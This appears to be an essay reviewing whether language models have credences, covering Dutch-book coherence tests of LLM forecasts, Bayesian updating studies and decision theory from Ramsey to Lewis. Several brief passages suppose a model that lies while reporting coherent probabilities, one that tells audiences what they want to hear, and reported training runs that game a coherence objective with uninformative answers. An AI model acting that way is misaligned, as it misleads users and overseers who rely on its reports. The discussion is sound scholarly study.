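In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so he keeps a third of the difference, about 0.011.

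The same number also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. If the model raised its first two figures by 0.011 and lowered the third by 0.011, they would be coherent. In general, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest d such that moving each probability by at most d can make the set coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar ran the procedure on 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025. The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was 0.0021 per unit staked. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of this. Random variation between runs wasn't the main cause either, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

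Andrews and Sarkar describe incoherence as common and often sizable. In GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models they tested, it was common but small, and adjustments of about 0.2 percentage points would usually have removed it. In the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, the average adjustment needed was 0.199, or about 20 percentage points.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, extends a known proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers the total Brier loss in every possible outcome. For example, if the model that gave 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A had given 0.55 and 0.45, its total loss would have been 0.405 instead of 0.41 if A happened, and 0.605 instead of 0.61 if it didn't. The improvement is tiny, which may help explain why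 the 15 models' average Brier losses ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, even though their guaranteed losses to the bookmaker differed by a factor of about 100.

### Related events and irrelevant remarks

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions involved more than one stock. Andrews and Sarkar showed it the returns of two stocks and asked about each separately, then about combinations such as "stock A falls below −1 and stock B rises above 1". Adding the 16 combined events raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test.

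Part of this increase was inevitable, because adding events gives the bookmaker more possible bets and can never lower his best profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related. In the closely related sets, some of the combined events (all four for pairs of stocks, two of the four for pairs of days) made up one of the simple events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the looser sets, each combined event belonged to a different simple event. The guaranteed profit was 0.001 higher in the closely related sets for pairs of stocks and 0.002 higher for pairs of days.

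This comparison still doesn't show that the model reasons worse about closely related events. The probabilities in those sets must satisfy one more equation, so a forecaster who made the same small random errors on every question would also look less coherent on them. There is better evidence that the longer prompt itself reduced coherence, because even the model's answers about one stock at a time were less coherent when the prompt covered two stocks than when it covered only that one.

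Irrelevant remarks had a stronger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and six of them made the answers significantly less coherent. These included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Coherence fell most when the person said they were optimistic about the stock or made an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70%. In the worst cases, the guaranteed profit rose about tenfold.

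The guess of 70% may make the answers so inconsistent because it accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose a model would otherwise give probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A, and the guess moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The answers become 0.61 and 0.43, which add up to 1.04. A forecaster could reasonably take the guess as evidence about one event, but not as evidence for both the event and its opposite.

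Relevant information didn't always make the model's forecasts more coherent either. Telling it how many of the 60 returns fell in each range helped, but naming the company made the forecasts less coherent, and adding a news headline made them much less coherent. A headline is a good reason to change a forecast, but to stay coherent the model has to make matching changes in 14 separate sessions, none of which includes its answers from the others.

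### Separate conversations and single dialogues

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three simple requirements with questions about politics, business and other current events. Extensionality requires two descriptions of the same event to get the same probability. Monotonicity requires that an event never get a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. Normalisation requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, broke all three when it answered each question in a separate conversation:

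| Requirement | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | Death toll from that conflict reaches four figures before 2027: 10% |
| Monotonicity | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of it: 80% |
| Normalisation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not do so: 88% |

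Each failure allows a Dutch book. In the Donbass example, a bookmaker buys a ticket on the 70% threshold from the model for $0.60 and sells the model a ticket on the 75% threshold for $0.80. The 70% ticket wins whenever the 75% ticket does, so the bookmaker keeps at least $0.20.

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini, Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model from Alibaba, on ten scenarios for each requirement. When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and requirement had a failure rate above 50%. All three models did much better when they answered the questions in one dialogue, with their earlier answers in the context window. Gemini then failed in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma in one.

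The high failure rates in separate conversations are partly due to the scoring, which counts any deviation as a failure. The researchers also sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model could fail extensionality by chance, for example by answering 30% in one conversation and 31% in the next. At least one pair of questions also wasn't equivalent. One asked whether federal courts would "block" certain postal voting restrictions, and the other asked whether they would "strike down" the same restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% were reasonable.

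The table shows that many failures were too large to dismiss in this way. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found similar gaps in an earlier generation of models. They averaged five answers to each question, which reduces the effect of random sampling. Even so, GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 85% or more than 115% in 46 of 100 cases.

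Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no persistent representation that keeps their probabilities consistent across separate conversations. Andrews and Sarkar's results fit this conclusion, since GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce when it gave all 14 probabilities in a single reply.

Coherent answers in a single dialogue are weaker evidence of a stable credence than they seem. A model that has just given a blockade of Taiwan a 35% chance can work out the chance of no blockade by subtracting 35 from 100, however it arrived at the 35%. To test for a stable credence, researchers could ask the questions in the opposite order in a new dialogue. If the model then gives 88% to no blockade and 12% to a blockade, its answers are coherent within each dialogue, but its probability for a blockade has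 changed from 35% to 12%.

If each conversation is a separate instance of the model, a bookmaker who trades with several of them is exploiting a disagreement between instances. He could do the same with two people whose credences are each coherent, buying a ticket from a pessimist for $0.40 and selling it to an optimist for $0.60. Dutch books across conversations therefore count against attributing one set of credences to the model, but they don't show whether each instance has a coherent set of its own.

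Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect a model's probabilities to differ somewhat between conversations. Suppose half the writers whose text a model is trained on assert a claim and the other half deny it. Those who assert it wrote 60% of the formal texts, and those who deny it wrote 60% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal prompt and 0.4 after an informal one. More data won't remove the difference, because both predictions are correct. Style is evidence about who wrote a training text, but a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

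The argument applies most directly to the first phase of training, and later training could reduce the effect. It also doesn't explain the Taiwan example, since the two questions have the same style and differ only by a "not".

### Changing probabilities over time

Coherence also constrains how an agent should respond to evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses should change in proportion to how much better one of them predicts the evidence:

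new ratio = old ratio × P(evidence given the first) ÷ P(evidence given the second)

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this in models that had only been pretrained. For instance, they measured a model's probabilities for "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the continuation of "My favourite author is", with and without a preceding remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They also measured the remark's probability after each author's name. Under Bayes' theorem, these last two probabilities determine how much the remark should change the ratio of Shakespeare's probability to Austen's, which can then be compared with the measured change.

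Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the required and actual changes, both on a logarithmic scale, over 6,460 such cases. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and was generally higher for larger models. A model whose changes were always half the required size on this scale would still have a perfect coefficient of 1, so a high coefficient doesn't show that the changes were the right size. Every model changed the ratio too little on average. When the evidence should have quadrupled the ratio, the Qwen model typically only doubled it.

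Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a string of tokens may be a poor proxy for a belief that guides action. They also tested small models, and newer ones can do much better when they can reason before answering. In one of Filbry and colleagues' problems, Gemma 4 31B had to identify a fictional protein from a measurement. The correct probability for the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it had to answer immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first. But the prompt supplied all the necessary probabilities, so the result shows only that Gemma can apply Bayes' theorem to given numbers. It doesn't show that Gemma revises its own credences correctly.

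An agent can also lose money for certain if its probabilities today don't match the ones it expects to have later. Suppose the walker's credence in rain on Saturday is 0.6, and she will read a weather forecast tomorrow. She thinks the forecast is equally likely to be good or bad, and her credence will move to 0.2 if it is good and 0.8 if it is bad. So she expects her credence tomorrow to be 0.5 on average, although it is 0.6 today. A bookmaker who knows this can make three trades:

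1. Today, he sells her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for $0.60.
2. Today, he also pays her $0.50 for a promise that tomorrow she will give him whatever a rain ticket is then worth to her.
3. Tomorrow, he buys a rain ticket from her at her new price.

Tomorrow she pays $0.20 or $0.80 to keep her promise and receives the same amount for the ticket. She then holds one rain ticket and has sold another, so she loses $0.10 whatever the weather.

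Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much of an agent's wealth a bookmaker can take in this way. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the agent's current probability and the average probability it expects to have later. The agent starts with wealth 1 and must always have enough money to pay out on everything it has sold, without relying on anything it has bought. If the bookmaker trades α tickets, the agent's wealth falls to 1 − αD, and it may have to pay out α. He can therefore trade at most 1/(1 + D) tickets, and the agent's sure loss is at most

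D/(1 + D)

When the difference is 0.1, as in the walker's case, the bookmaker can take about 9% of her wealth. Reason and colleagues prove that the bookmaker can't take more with any other set of trades at the agent's prices.

They applied their methods to statistical models, not language models. A researcher could run a similar test on a chatbot by asking for the probability of an event and the probability of each possible piece of news about it. She could then give each piece of news to a separate copy of the conversation and check whether the new probabilities, weighted by the probability of each piece of news, average to the original one.

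A large difference wouldn't show how much harm it does. In Reason and colleagues' experiments, more incoherent models tended to have more distorted estimates of which data would be most useful to collect, but the harm from a resulting bad choice depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Reason and colleagues therefore treat incoherence only as a warning.

### Faulty credences or none

Whether incoherence is a fault depends on the kind of system. Hofweber and colleagues call a system irrational if it breaks norms that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if the norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster. They class models that have only learnt to predict text as arational. Such a model is supposed to match its training text, which was written by people who contradict one another, so requiring it to be consistent would conflict with its task. If training has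 also given a model's internal states the aim of being true, the norm of consistency does apply, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

On this view, the models in Imran and colleagues' study weren't irrational when they adjusted their probabilities too little, but a chatbot trained to be truthful may be irrational when it gives 35% to a blockade and 88% to no blockade. Hofweber and colleagues' account of credence allows such failures. Their normalised bridge principle counts only yes and no answers, and a model responds to a claim and its negation in separate prompts, so the formula doesn't make the two credences add up to 1.

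A more radical view is that a grossly incoherent model has no credences to criticise. Filbry and colleagues come close to this when they treat coherence as a precondition for interpreting a model's outputs as a probability distribution. The view follows from a strict behaviourist reading, on which an agent has credences only if a single probability assignment fits its choices. A mentalist can reply that the model has a definite internal credence in each claim and that some of these credences conflict.

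Taken strictly, the radical view implies that people don't have credences either, since nobody is perfectly coherent. A more plausible version treats having credences as a matter of degree, which Andrews and Sarkar's measure helps to quantify. If a model's probabilities are all within 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set, calling it 70% confident is harmless. But if the nearest coherent set differs by 20 points, the same description could be badly misleading, and would be useless for predicting whether the model will take a bet that requires a credence of 0.6.

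Failures of extensionality are the most damaging. A credence is an attitude to a proposition, so if "at least 1,000 deaths" gets 3% and "four figures" gets 10%, the numbers seem to track the wording instead of the proposition. People are also sensitive to wording and can miss that two complicated descriptions are equivalent, but that excuse is hard to accept for a model that can easily explain what "four figures" means.

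All these tests use stated or output probabilities, and a model may not act on either. The models that Pal and colleagues tested often bet against their recorded confidence, so a Dutch book built from a model's statements might win nothing from its actual choices. If those choices were exploitable, the cause could be inconsistent preferences rather than inconsistent probabilities.

Coherence also doesn't show that the numbers are the model's own beliefs, as Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge. A spreadsheet that reported the proportion of the 60 past returns in each range would pass their basic test perfectly. A model that had learnt to lie could also report a coherent set of probabilities different from its own, and Hofweber and colleagues say their account of credence doesn't work for such models.

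Training a model to avoid Dutch books could make coherence even less informative. Dragonevskiy trained models against an opponent that searched for profitable bets. This greatly reduced the profit available from bets on claims and their negations, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. A model that gives 50% to every claim and 50% to its negation can't lose on such pairs, just as a model trained only for calibration can succeed by giving worthless answers with confidence 0. Adding a reward for calibration stopped the models from ending up with uninformative answers. Even then, Dragonevskiy found that a 7-billion-parameter model looked coherent partly because it was almost certain about most claims. Giving 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation is coherent whether or not the claim is true.

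## Defining belief by its role in choice

Bets and scoring rules are ways to measure a credence, but they don't explain what a credence is. One influential view defines it by its function, just as a can opener is anything that opens cans, whatever its design. On this view, a credence is any state that combines with preferences to produce action. Ramsey described the degree of a belief as a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it".

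Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's joint definition of belief and desire. To believe that it will rain is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it did rain and your other beliefs were true. To desire rain is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring rain about if your beliefs were true. Since each definition depends on the other attitude, a single choice can't reveal either one. Ramsey's solution was to collect enough choices to work out both.

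### Ramsey's method

Ramsey measured utilities first, so that he didn't have to assume that money has a constant value. The walker could go through his procedure as follows:

1. **Find an even-chance proposition.** The experimenter picks something the walker doesn't care about in itself, such as whether a certain library book has an even number of pages. She prefers a bicycle to a radio. If she is indifferent between "bicycle if even, radio if odd" and "radio if even, bicycle if odd", her credence in "even" is 0.5. If it were higher, she would want the bicycle attached to "even".
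2. **Scale utilities.** The experimenter sets the radio at 0 and a holiday, which she likes best, at 100. She is indifferent between getting the bicycle for certain and getting the holiday if the number is even and the radio if it is odd. The bicycle is therefore halfway between them, at 50. A piano that she values exactly as much as an even-chance gamble between the bicycle and the holiday is at 75.
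3. **Read off credences.** The experimenter offers her either the piano for certain, or the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the radio if it doesn't. If she is indifferent, her credence in rain is 0.75.

The last step uses the formula

cr(X) = [u(gamble) − u(outcome if X is false)] ÷ [u(outcome if X is true) − u(outcome if X is false)]

An agent's credence in X can be calculated from how much it values a gamble on X. The credence equals the value of the gamble minus the value of the outcome if X is false, divided by the difference in value between the outcome if X is true and the outcome if X is false. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, calls this the betting formula. It follows from the definition of expected utility, provided that the credences in X and not-X add up to 1. For example, if an agent values a piano at 75, and values the piano equally with a gamble that yields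 an outcome worth 100 if X is true and 0 if X is false, then its credence in X is (75 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.75.

The calculation assumes that the holiday is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Ramsey meant his outcomes to be complete courses of events, so a rainy holiday and a dry one are different outcomes. That removes the ambiguity but makes some of the gambles impossible, since nobody can offer her a dry holiday on condition that it rains.

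### Savage's theorem

Savage's 1954 theorem works out credences and utilities together. He starts with states of the world, such as rain or no rain, and consequences, such as getting wet. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, go through his seven axioms, which in simplified form require the following of an agent:

1. She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive: if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
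2. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, she ignores those states when choosing between them.
3. Her ranking of consequences is the same in every state she cares about.
4. Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
5. She prefers at least one consequence to another.
6. She can divide the states into events so small that changing an act's consequence in any one of them doesn't upset a strict preference.
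7. If she likes every possible consequence of one act at least as much as the whole of another act, she likes the first act at least as much.

The second axiom is the sure-thing principle. Suppose horses A, B and C are running, and she prefers $100 if A wins to $100 if B wins. She must then prefer $100 if A or C wins to $100 if B or C wins, because both bets pay out if C wins.

The first five axioms yield a ranking of events by how likely she thinks they are. Rain ranks above snow if she would rather bet on rain. The sixth axiom makes it possible to turn the ranking into numbers. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences of heads and tails. If she would rather bet on rain than on getting one of 614 of these sequences, but would rather bet on getting one of 615 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006.

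Savage proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all seven axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility for some bounded utility function and exactly one probability function. The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if she had these functions, and she needn't know what they are.

Savage's theory also requires the walker to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an act that keeps her dry in a downpour without an umbrella and soaks her under a blue sky. Elliott quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who finds "mostly smoke and mirrors" in the way such theories obtain unique credences.

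### Preferences over propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker did without impossible acts. In their theory an agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome learning that they are true. The desirability of "A or B", where A and B can't both be true, is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. Rearranging this gives

P(A) ÷ P(B) = [des(A or B) − des(B)] ÷ [des(A) − des(A or B)]

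Suppose sunshine has desirability 10 for the walker, cloud has 4, and "sunshine or cloud" has 6. The ratio of her probability for sunshine to her probability for cloud is (6 − 4) ÷ (10 − 6), or one half, so she thinks cloud is twice as likely as sunshine. The calculation requires no bet. Jeffrey's theory also handles a holiday whose value depends on the weather, because "a holiday in the rain" has its own desirability.

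The drawback is that the probabilities usually aren't unique. Suppose the walker gives a dry day probability 0.5 and desirability 1, and rain probability 0.5 and desirability −1. An observer can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + d/2, where d is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. A dry day then has probability 0.75 and desirability 0.67, and rain has probability 0.25 and desirability −2. As long as every original desirability is safely above −2, her ranking of all propositions stays the same. Every change of this kind is ruled out only if her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, which is hard to believe of anyone.

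### The same choices from different credences

Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only if each consequence has the same utility in every state, and choices don't reveal whether that is true.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a prize if E is true and the same prize if E is false. At least two interpretations fit:

| Interpretation | Expected gain from the ticket on E | Expected gain from the ticket on not-E |
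|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.5 in E, and the prize is always worth 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Credence 0.25 in E, and the prize is worth 3 if E is true and 1 if it is false | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |

Offering more bets doesn't distinguish the two interpretations if E triples the value of every prize. Every bet's expected gain is then 1.5 times as large on the second interpretation as on the first, so both imply the same choices.

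Pawitan and Lee describe the third and fourth axioms as the pillars that separate belief from value, because they require an agent's preferences to be independent of the state. But an agent can satisfy both axioms if her credence in E is 0.25 and she cares three times as much about the differences between consequences when E is true, because she still ranks the consequences the same way in either case. An observer who applied Savage's theorem to her choices would conclude that her credence was 0.5.

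A strict behaviourist can accept 0.5 and deny that there is any further fact about the agent's credence. Anyone who thinks that the agent might really have credence 0.25 needs other evidence. Baccelli (2017) examines this problem, which economists call state-dependent utility, and discusses using hypothetical preferences to solve it. For example, an experimenter could ask the agent which ticket she would choose if she knew that a fair coin had settled whether E was true. If she would still be indifferent, the prize is worth the same to her whether or not E is true. If it is worth three times as much to her when E is true, she would choose the ticket on E.

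An experimenter could create this hypothetical situation for a language model by changing the prompt. The model's answer would help only if the new prompt changed its credence in E but not its preferences.

### Real agents and other roles

Even if the utilities are known, an observer can explain an agent's choices without describing its beliefs as probabilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed this by replacing each credence p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. The b values for a claim and its negation add up to 11, so they aren't probabilities. But an agent who weights utilities by (b − 1)/9 makes exactly the same choices as one who maximises expected utility with p. So orderly preferences don't prove that the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability.

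The natural reply is that b is just p on another scale, as Fahrenheit is to Celsius. Elliott says his defence doesn't depend on which numbers are used, and the betting formula gives a reason to prefer a scale from 0 to 1, because it measures how far a gamble's value lies between the values of its outcomes. This answers the worry about measurement, although Zynda is still right that the theorem alone can't prove that anyone is coherent. The point also matters for probes, because an internal state in a language model could work as a credence without being a number between 0 and 1, as long as it had the right influence on what the model did.

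Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg object that real people don't satisfy the axioms. In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.1 × u($2.5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller. Savage made the same choices, but later changed the second because he regarded it as a mistake.

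Elliott replies that nearly every rival to expected utility theory keeps its basic structure. The rivals still combine beliefs with utilities, and some add a third factor, such as an attitude to risk. Researchers could therefore infer credences with whichever theory best describes how people choose. This is a reasonable research programme, but a third factor adds another unknown. Suppose someone values a ticket at a quarter of the value of its prize. Under expected utility theory, her credence that it will win is 0.25. If she is cautious and weights the prize by the square of her credence, her credence is 0.5.

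David Christensen objects that beliefs do more than guide choices. If the walker is nearly sure that her brother has missed his train, this belief can explain why she is worried, why she concludes that he will be late for dinner, and why she is surprised when he walks in. A definition based only on preferences leaves out these other roles.

Elliott's position allows for these other roles. He distinguishes what it takes to have a belief of a given strength from what justifies measuring that strength with a number, and he gives preferences a unique importance only for the second. Having the belief may require more than the right preferences, so a system whose choices all fit a credence of 0.7 might still not have a belief of that strength.

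### A monk who wants nothing

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's counterexample is a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain he sees is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so he has no reason to take or refuse any bet. They argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account that ties credence conceptually to preference can be right.

Elliott makes the case more precise with two monks, Zee and Zed. We can suppose that Zee has credence 0.9 that the mountain is Everest and Zed has credence 0.2. Neither cares about money, so a ticket that pays $1 if the mountain is Everest is worth nothing to either of them. Their preferences are identical, so nobody could tell from those preferences that their credences differ.

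Elliott thinks the problem is not limited to a monk with no preferences, because agents with ordinary desires can also have preferences that fit more than one set of credences. He therefore thinks it misses the point to object that such a monk is impossible because even monks prefer to avoid pain. Savage's fifth axiom excludes the monk, but the credences are unique only under much stronger assumptions, such as the one about impossible acts.

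His own reply is that the monk example refutes a view few people have held, that an agent's actual preferences at a given time always determine its credences. Ramsey and Savage claimed only to measure the credences of agents who satisfy their axioms, and the monk doesn't satisfy them. Ramsey also treated beliefs as causes of preferences, which allows for a belief that happens not to cause any.

A defender of the functional definition can add that a sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. If Zee came to want money, he would bet on Everest at odds that Zed would refuse. This is a good answer unless acquiring the desire would change the belief, as it might in a monk whose calm lets him see clearly. David Lewis's view of pain suggests another answer. He thought a state could be pain in someone even if it had none of the usual effects on him, because it had those effects in most of his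 kind. Similarly, Zee's state could count as a credence of 0.9 because it makes most people bet on Everest.

Suppose that a language model trained only to predict text wants nothing. If we offer it a bet, it will continue the text with whatever a person in such a passage would probably say. We can't infer its credences from its answer, but the monk example shows that this doesn't prove it has none.

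Unlike a monk, a model can be copied, and developers can train the copy to pursue points while leaving most of its parameters unchanged. If an internal state that already tracked a claim then began to control bets on that claim, including on subjects absent from the new training, it would be reasonable to say that the original model had a state that could play the role of a credence. If the developers had to retrain the whole model first, the training might have created the credence instead of revealing it. Lewis's suggestion is harder to apply, because it isn't clear whether such a model's kind is other text predictors, which also have no desires, or the chatbots that developers make from them.

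### Evidence and inference

The monk seems to have beliefs partly because we assume that he would respond to evidence. If the clouds parted and showed the outline of K2, he would become less confident that the mountain was Everest and that he was in Nepal. A model without preferences could also have credences that respond to evidence, and researchers could look for them without offering it bets or rewards.

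The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state isn't a belief unless it can change in response to strong counter-evidence. This seems to be a problem for language models, whose parameters are usually fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from the text in their context window. They cite research in which GPT-2, given a series of examples in its prompt, improved much as an agent following Bayes' theorem would. Models usually don't retain what they learn from one conversation to the next, but people forget things too. The reply may apply only to beliefs that a model forms while processing a particular text. The information stored in its parameters doesn't change during the conversation, so it might not count as belief by Helton's standard.

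Responding to evidence isn't enough for having credences, however. A spam filter raises its probability that a message is junk when it finds the word "lottery", and few people would say that it believes anything. The filter's number affects only one decision, whereas the monk's confidence about the mountain connects to what he thinks about his location, his route home and the accuracy of his map. The more inferences and decisions a state can affect, the more useful it is to call it a credence. The filter and a language model therefore differ largely in degree.

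### Interpreting a language model

Lewis also tried to say how all the evidence about an agent determines its beliefs and desires. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagined someone who knew every physical fact about a person and wanted to work out what that person believed and desired. Elliott describes two principles for choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute to the person. Rationalisation favours credences and utilities that make the person's behaviour maximise expected utility. Charity favours credences that would be reasonable given the person's evidence, and desires that make sense for a being of that kind with that history.

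We can often use charity to choose between interpretations that fit the same behaviour. If E is "the coin landed heads" and the agent is an ordinary person who has seen the coin, it makes more sense to attribute credence 0.5 than credence 0.25 and a strange preference for winning when the coin lands heads. But Lewis said little about how to weigh the two principles when they conflict.

Charity is unusually easy to apply to a language model's beliefs, because developers can keep a record of everything the model has read, which no one can do for a person. It is unusually hard to apply to the model's desires, because the model's training history doesn't settle which desires are reasonable to attribute to it.

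Goldstein and Levinstein use "interpretationism" for the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever its internal states are like. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have also applied this view to ChatGPT. In response to the doubt that producing text may be too limited a kind of action, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs.

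Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, offer better evidence. They break a task into parts, write code, test it and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to say that an agent edited a function because it believed the function was broken and wanted the tests to pass. This explanation doesn't require a degree of belief. A credence becomes useful when the agent has to decide whether to check its code. If checking takes one minute and an undetected bug would waste 20, the agent should check only when its credence that the code is right is below 95%.

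Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. The first two are that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt and that many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Neither seems decisive, since employees also get their goals from others, and people with amnesia still have beliefs. The third reason, which they take from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, is more serious. Standing instructions, the user's request and several stages of training all shape an agent's behaviour, and these influences may not produce a single set of desires. If they don't, an observer has no stable utilities from which to infer credences.

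They think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They suggest two replies. The first is that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The instance playing chess would want to win and have no interest in the poetry that another instance is writing. The second is that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without changing its beliefs.

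The first reply fits the evidence about Dutch books, where models were more coherent within a dialogue than across several. But if we accept it, an observer can no longer combine choices from different sessions, and a single session may contain too few choices to determine a credence. The second reply can be tested. If it is right, the model's statements should vary with what its audience wants to hear, while choices the audience never sees should stay the same.

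### Four criteria for an internal state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models. They argue that bets and scoring rules fail because a model can't receive payment and may not care about money. They also wrote in 2024 that models don't make long-term plans, a claim that coding agents have since made less convincing. Their positive argument, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that researchers should look for a state inside the model that plays the role of belief, because they can read and alter every number there. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that a state can meet to varying degrees.

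**Accuracy** requires the state to be right about claims we would expect the model to get right. If the state comes in degrees, it should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule. Researchers apply the rule to what they decode from the model, so the test doesn't depend on the model trying to score well. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model trained on lies could have reasonable but false beliefs. They still prefer accuracy to reasonableness because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help to explain why a model succeeds.

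The state should be **coherent**, meaning that it roughly obeys the laws of probability and stays the same when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence also covers combined sentences, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was French" should work when "and" joins them.

**Uniformity** means that the same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise researchers couldn't use it on questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found cases where truth seemed to correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity for affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this criterion is partly about usefulness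 to researchers. A model could track truth differently for every subject, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

The model should use the state to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the state and checking whether performance gets worse.

Accuracy and coherence together aren't enough to make a state a belief, since a state that tracks "true and commonly believed" could meet both criteria. Use is the criterion closest to Ramsey's idea, but it brings back the problem of unknown preferences. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from more accurate beliefs but would use them differently. A researcher who alters a state and sees the output change therefore still has to know the model's goals to tell whether it used the state as a belief.

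The criterion must also be stricter to identify degrees of belief, because an all-or-nothing state that flips the model from "true" to "false" would satisfy it. A credence should have graded effects. For example, raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 should change the model's decision when the threshold lies between these values, but not when the threshold is 0.5 or 0.9.

### When reports and choices conflict

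These accounts differ most clearly when a model's statements and choices conflict. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence that its code will pass a test, but is indifferent between accepting and declining a contract that pays $1 if the code passes and costs $1 if it fails. If gaining a dollar matters as much to the model as losing one, its indifference fits a credence of 0.5.

| Account | How choice relates to belief | The model's credence in this case |
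|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's betting quotient | Belief consists in betting dispositions | 0.5, whatever the model says |
| Ramsey's method | Belief causes choice, so choice measures it under suitable conditions | 0.5 if the model maximises expected utility and the two dollars matter equally |
| Lewis's interpretation | Choice must fit together with the agent's evidence and likely desires | Whatever makes the best sense of everything the model does |
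| Scoring rule | The report is itself a choice, and is evidence of belief if the score motivates it | 0.8 if the model was trying to get a good score |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Choice is evidence about whether an internal state guides behaviour | Whatever the state represents, which may be neither 0.5 nor 0.8 |

Lewis's approach could support a credence of 0.8, if the model is reporting accurately and strongly dislikes failing, or 0.5, if it is overstating its confidence. The same two explanations may apply to Barkan and colleagues' software contracts. An interpreter choosing between them would want to see whether the model was just as reluctant when it could lose a dollar without failing at anything.

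A behaviourist can't ignore the model's report, because saying "80%" is also behaviour. A complete interpretation has to explain it, for instance by a desire to reassure the user. The betting quotient is the least plausible account in the table because it is the only one that determines the model's degree of belief from a single kind of behaviour.

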